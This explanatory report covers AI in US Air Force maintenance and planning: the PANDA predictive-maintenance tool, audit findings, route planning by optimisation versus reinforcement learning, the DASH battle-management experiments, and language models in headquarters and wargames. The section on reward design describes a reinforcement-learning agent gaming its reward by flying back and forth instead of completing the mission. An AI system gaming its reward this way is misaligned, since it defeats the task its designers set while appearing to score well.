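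The argument depends on the algorithm learning about each combination separately. *Optimal data pooling for shared learning in maintenance operations* (2023) presents a model in which several warehouses have the same unknown rate of demand, so a planner can estimate it from their total demand and then decide how many parts to send to each. Pooling avoids the fragmentation but requires the bases to be alike. Aircraft at a desert base and a coastal base may wear out different parts, and averaging their data would hide the difference. RAND's division of labour still gets most of the benefit of pooling, since a model can learn failure rates from all the records and pass them to ASM, which allocates the parts.

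### PANDA and the audits

The Air Force was already using algorithms to forecast failures when RAND published its study. Its main tool is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), which it developed with the software company C3 AI and made its system of record for predictive maintenance in 2023. According to C3 AI's *Improving U.S. Air Force Mission Capability with AI*, PANDA covers 3,110 aircraft of 16 types and has more than 800 active users.

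PANDA combines records from several maintenance systems. It uses language-processing models to extract from free-text notes what work the mechanics did and how long each part had lasted. PANDA then uses these lifetimes to set the number of flying hours after which a crew should replace the part. For three large aircraft, the B-1B, C-5 and KC-135, it also checks sensor readings for signs of wear.

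So the Air Force had solved part of the data problem for some purposes, and was using times to failure much as RAND recommended. But PANDA mostly supports a different decision, which is when to replace a part on a particular aircraft. C3 AI's account mentions long-range supply forecasts but not readiness spares packages. Thresholds also help only with parts that wear out. If a part fails at a constant rate, as the Poisson formula assumes, a new one is as likely to fail in the next hour as the old one, so early replacement wastes a spare.

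The evidence that PANDA works comes largely from its suppliers. AWS, the Amazon company that hosts it, says the tool has helped the Air Force predict hundreds of failures. Judging that figure requires knowing how many failures PANDA missed and how many healthy parts crews removed on its advice. The second number is hard to obtain, because once a crew removes a part, no one can observe whether it would have failed in service. The fall in readiness up to 2024 does not show that PANDA is useless, since aging aircraft and parts shortages unrelated to PANDA can also lower readiness.

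Government auditors have been more reserved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noted in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the Department of Defense had issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 but that the services had made limited progress until recently. *Is AI the right fit for predictive military maintenance?*, a Cipher Brief opinion column on that audit and one by the department's inspector general, reports that the services had not consistently tracked adoption. The Air Force counted the parts that crews removed each month because of forecasts, but these counts do not show whether the removals helped. Cohen (2022), in *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?*, reports officials' estimate that predictive maintenance had saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

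GAO also found that mechanics were reluctant to work on equipment that hadn't broken yet. On one Navy ship, the crew ignored the software's prompts, partly because some algorithms were wrong. Engineers then corrected the algorithms and trainers coached the crew, who followed more of the prompts in a second trial.

### How far adoption had gone by 2026

In the summer of 2026, Air Force officials said that most of their AI work on maintenance and supply was still experimentation or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. The Air Force regularly used reliability software for the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport. It was also experimenting with tools to identify the F-16 parts most likely to ground the jet.

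The B-52 bomber, which has decades of maintenance records, was due to get AI maintenance tools within a year. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees bomber programmes, called turning such records into reliable advice "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees transport and tanker aircraft, was asking suppliers what data their systems used and how they handled bad records. Other officials were considering using large language models to find weak points in supply chains. Such models can read scattered documents, which may make records easier to extract.

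*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests that these institutional problems extend well beyond Air Force maintenance. It sorts the barriers into eight groups, from technical problems and culture to testing and oversight. The manager of an Army AI programme said in 2024 that the Army's data were unlabelled and "spread out all over the place", and a Navy official reported that the Navy captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. The department also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025, including some of the people who understood the old systems.

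This is only indirect evidence about spares, because Steckler's case study is autonomous drones, which need components and factories that a maintenance model doesn't. He expects software to be easier to build and spread. Still, given his evidence and the officials' account, the obstacles RAND met in the Air Force's databases have probably eased in some programmes and persisted in many others. Steckler thinks a total war against an equal opponent would remove most of the barriers, but that the changes might then come too late.

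## Problems without a fixed answer: mission planning and wargames

Mission planners also have few records. Zhang, Xu and colleagues pointed out in the RAND report *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020) that pilots have flown very few real missions against air defences, and virtually all of them succeeded. A model trained on those missions would have almost no failures to learn from. Researchers can replace the missing records with simulated flights, as RAND did for volume 5, but the best route may still change as soon as the enemy does something new. In many wargames, nobody can define a best move at all.

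### Two ways to plan a route

A simple operations research (OR) planner divides the airspace into short legs and estimates, for each leg, the probability p that air defences will shoot down an aircraft flying it. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving a whole route is

S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A direct route of three legs with risks of 1, 10 and 1 per cent gives an 88.2 per cent chance of survival. A detour of five legs with a 2 per cent risk on each gives 90.4 per cent, so the longer route is safer.

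To find the safest route, the planner gives each leg a "length" of −ln(1 − p) and looks for the shortest path. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which lets the planner use a standard method such as Dijkstra's algorithm. This algorithm always extends the shortest partial route it has found. When the shortest one ends at the target, every alternative is at least as long, so no route is safer for that map and those probabilities.

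Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy, a function that takes the current situation (position, fuel, known threats) and returns an action, such as turning left. Nearly all the computing happens during training, over many simulated flights. When the system later needs a route, it applies the policy in a fraction of a second instead of searching the map. But a single policy has to cover every situation in the simulator, so it usually only approximates the best route for any one of them.

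This explains why AI did worse in Scholl and colleagues' simulation, though RAND's summary gives no scores or running times to show by how much.

*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* was the forerunner of this work, and Li Ang Zhang co-wrote both reports. For the 2020 report, Zhang, Xu and colleagues connected open-source learning software to a standard Department of Defense combat simulator and trained agents on highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles. The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effects of jammers and decoys. Training was inefficient, however, and sometimes collapsed, with a policy losing what it had learned. A newer algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reduced the risk of collapse by limiting how far each training step could change the policy. The team could not say how much computing they would need for a realistic mission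 with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites.

### When a new threat appears

Suppose a missile battery that nobody knew about switches on its radar while the aircraft are in flight. The OR planner then has to run again on a new map. If that takes five minutes, an aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 75 km, compared with 2.5 km if an answer comes in ten seconds.

Scholl and colleagues saw this as the best use of RL for now, either on board a drone or at a headquarters that sends out new flight plans in seconds rather than minutes. The first plan need not be very good, because it gives the aircraft something to do immediately while operators work out a better one by their usual methods.

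OR is often fast, which weakens the case for RL. For one aircraft on a modest map, an ordinary computer can rerun a shortest-path search almost instantly. Reid, Champagne and Gaw, reviewing earlier work on routing, describe Sparse A* Search, a method from 2000 that planned in real time around threats whose locations changed. Planning gets harder when many aircraft have to act together. Ten aircraft with five possible routes each have 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations of routes, before accounting for timing or jamming.

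Results in favour of RL also depend on which method researchers compare it with. In the master's thesis *Karmaşık Ortamlarda Dinamik Tehdit Seviyesi Ayrımına Dayalı Jet Savaş Uçakları İçin Gelişmiş Yol Planlama*, Yücel reports that a trained planner for fighter jet routes coped with rapidly changing threats, while RRT*, a conventional planner that builds a route from randomly chosen points, succeeded only 16.6 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that a trained policy can handle moving threats. It is weaker evidence against OR in general, because basic RRT* plans for a fixed map and other methods can repair a route as the map changes.

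The Air Force can also combine optimisation with a simulated enemy. Breaking Defense (2024) describes ARTIV, an airlift planning program that uses mathematical optimisation to choose the best combination of aircraft, crews, routes and bases. A second component uses game theory and intelligence data to predict how an adversary might disrupt the plan, and recommends backups. This prepares planners for some disruptions, but not for those the component fails to predict.

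### How a bad reward produces a bad route

An RL system learns whatever behaviour scores well under its reward function. For example, a direct route might take 30 minutes, with eight of them in range of enemy radar, while a detour takes 50 minutes, with one in range. The designer awards 200 points for reaching the target and then has to decide what to deduct.

| Deduction per minute in radar range | Deduction per minute of flight | Direct route | Detour | Staying at base |
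|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 160 | 195 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | −1,800 | −50 | 0 |

The detour scores best under the first formula. A small deduction for flying time, perhaps meant to save fuel, makes the direct route score best, even though that route exposes the crew to radar for seven more minutes. If the designer makes the deduction for exposure very large to protect the crew, never taking off scores best.

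These errors are not unique to AI, because an optimiser with the same formula would make them too. Reinforcement learning adds a hazard of its own. A reward given only at the target is hard to learn from because an untrained policy seldom gets there, so designers often award points along the way. If an aircraft gains a point for each kilometre it moves closer to the target and loses nothing for moving away, it can score more by flying back and forth than by completing the mission. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warned that reward functions can change behaviour drastically and unexpectedly.

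### The Air Force's decision experiments

In 2025 the Air Force began testing AI on a broader kind of planning in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments near Nellis Air Force Base. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, the organisers use a digital model of more than 50 command-and-control decisions. DASH 1, in April 2025, focused on deciding which actions against a target or other object are possible, permissible and desirable.

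DASH 2 dealt with choosing a weapon for each target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without AI and then built tools to help them, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The organisers then compared crews working with and without the tools. DASH 3, with seven teams and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain, dealt with whole courses of action, such as the route, refuelling and supporting aircraft for a bomber attack. The DASH 2 results come from the Department of War account and from figures Major General Robert Claude gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The DASH 3 results come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release.

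| | DASH 2 (summer 2025) | DASH 3 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Build courses of action |
| Time with AI | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time without AI | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Valid options from AI | On par with people; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
| Valid options from people | No figure given | 48% |

The gain in speed is so large that doubts about the exact numbers hardly matter, but the quality figures need more care. In DASH 3, the 97 per cent is for the best tool and the 48 per cent is for typical human performance, so the average tool may have had a much smaller lead. Henley also doesn't say how many problems there were or who judged the answers. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point.

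In DASH 2, some of the AI's options used infrared-guided weapons in cloud, which can block their sensors. The tools had left out a factor that any experienced crew would consider, much as a designer might leave something out of a reward function. DASH 3 did not properly test a fix, because the simulation could not fully include weather, and staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

Having many options can also slow people down. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to review the solutions to one problem. Claude expected that a person would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future". Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, suggested in Air & Space Forces Magazine that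 the service keep AI's tasks narrow enough for operators to sense what a reasonable answer looks like. RAND similarly advises having operators review the routes an RL system proposes.

The experiments do not test RAND's main finding in volume 5, because they compared AI with people, not with OR. They also don't show which kind of AI did well. The organisers specified the inputs and expected outputs, and Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, told SIGNAL Media that everything in between was up to the companies. The official accounts discuss the risk that language models will invent answers, though Ohlund's team saw no invented answers in DASH 3. They do not identify any tool as a language model or a reinforcement learner. Some tools may have relied on ordinary optimisation, since matching weapons to targets is a classic OR problem.

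The series continued in 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* covers a May experiment that used several tools together. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later one, for which the Air Force Research Laboratory built a government-owned "orchestrator" that lets competing companies' applications run in one test environment. RAND had recommended something similar in 2024, urging the Air Force to build shared infrastructure and keep its planning tools connected. Edwards gives no speeds or error rates for the September results.

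### Language models at headquarters

Language models have meanwhile entered real planning. Central Command, for example, used Claude in Operation Epic Fury. These models can draft a plan from orders and intelligence reports without a simulator or a reward function for the particular mission. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system of this kind. He says AI could speed up operations, generate several courses of action and relieve staff of mental work.

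*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) notes that the US military has introduced AI tools at the general staff level, but that automated systems remain hard to deploy at scale in lower tactical units. Small units have fewer people and less time to check a plan.

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now the willingness to say no, rather than time. The 300 options per problem in DASH 2 support his point. When a plan took 19 minutes to write, the effort limited how many a commander had to consider. With AI, someone has to reject most of the plans, and for a large operation no one can know beforehand which one will work best.

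### What game-playing AI needs

When Geist and colleagues wrote the wargames volume, AI's success at games had raised hopes that it could make wargames more effective or help apply them to new problems. That success does not carry over easily because wargames differ from board games. Chess has fixed rules that define every legal move and its result, and a program can simulate a game in far less time than two people need to play one. Each game also ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which gives the program a score.

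Many wargames have no fixed list of moves and no rules that settle every outcome. In a game about a blockade, a player might ask an ally for the use of a port or leak a secret to a newspaper, and a human umpire has to decide what follows. Such a game often takes a day or more. Winning isn't the purpose, since a team that loses but discovers a flaw in its war plan may have learned more than the winners.

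Some wargames have strict rules and a computer simulation, and reinforcement learning can work well in these. British defence researchers trained an agent on 17,587 simulated runs of an air battle, and it then had a 91 per cent chance of beating a stronger force. If each run had been a one-day game with human players, the training would have taken 48 years. The limit on game-playing AI therefore applies mainly to open-ended games, where people argue about politics and intentions.

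### Player, umpire, designer and note-taker

AI can do several jobs in a wargame, and mistakes matter more in some than in others. Note-taking is probably the safest, because an analyst can check a doubtful summary against a recording. ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025) proposes that language models summarise the players' discussions as they happen and pick out the key decisions.

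A model that helps design a wargame might write the scenario, map captions or a fictional news report. Errors in this material do little harm as long as somebody reads it, because experts can correct them before anyone plays.

Using AI as the umpire is riskier. If a model wrongly rules that a missile attack closed an airfield, every later move depends on that ruling, and there is no recording of a real war to check it against. The problem is less obvious when AI plays the enemy, because it can make a sensible, well-explained move that the real enemy would never make.

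### Language models as players

Language models do not need fixed rules, a fast simulator or a score. They can read a description of a crisis and reply with any action that words can express. They can therefore take part in an open-ended wargame, which earlier game-playing systems could not, but it is harder to establish whether they play like the people they represent.

In 2024, researchers gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 107 national security experts, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed significantly in individual actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, which is a serious weakness in a tool for studying how different leaders behave.

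George Mason University's National Security Institute reported a different contrast in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), which describes a simulated conflict in the Taiwan Strait. People played one US National Security Council and AI played the other. The people repeatedly escalated and signalled that they would confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to contain the conflict. After an attack on a US satellite, for instance, the AI explored legal remedies. The human council's priorities shifted during the game from immediate provocations to strategic concerns, while the AI council's stayed essentially the same.

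One game is not enough to show whether AI is typically cautious, and the more aggressive team was not necessarily more realistic or wiser. Both experiments also used models that are now far out of date. Newer models may imitate experts better, but the experts are only guessing how China's leaders would act.

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that wargames are costly and opaque, and that foreign policy would benefit from more varied ideas and debate if academics, civil servants and ordinary citizens could run their own with AI. The AI would not have to imitate anyone accurately for this to work, because a surprising move is useful if it makes people discuss a possibility they had overlooked.

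RAND gaming researchers are more cautious in Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), which sets out a framework for deciding when to use language models that they consider untrustworthy. They are most concerned about simulated adversaries, which can give players a false sense of knowledge. If an analyst runs a Taiwan game 1,000 times and the simulated Chinese leadership chooses a blockade in 800 of them, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, but this measures only how consistently one model answers one prompt. The runs add no information about Beijing, so if the model is wrong about China, running it more often will just make the wrong answer look more certain.

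The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, have found a use that largely avoids this objection. Their software, Snow Globe, runs text-based wargames played by people, language models or both. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, recommends AI-enabled wargames as a quick way to test how well people and AI work together. The researchers want to see how an analyst reacts to a model's advice, including bad advice, and they can observe that directly.
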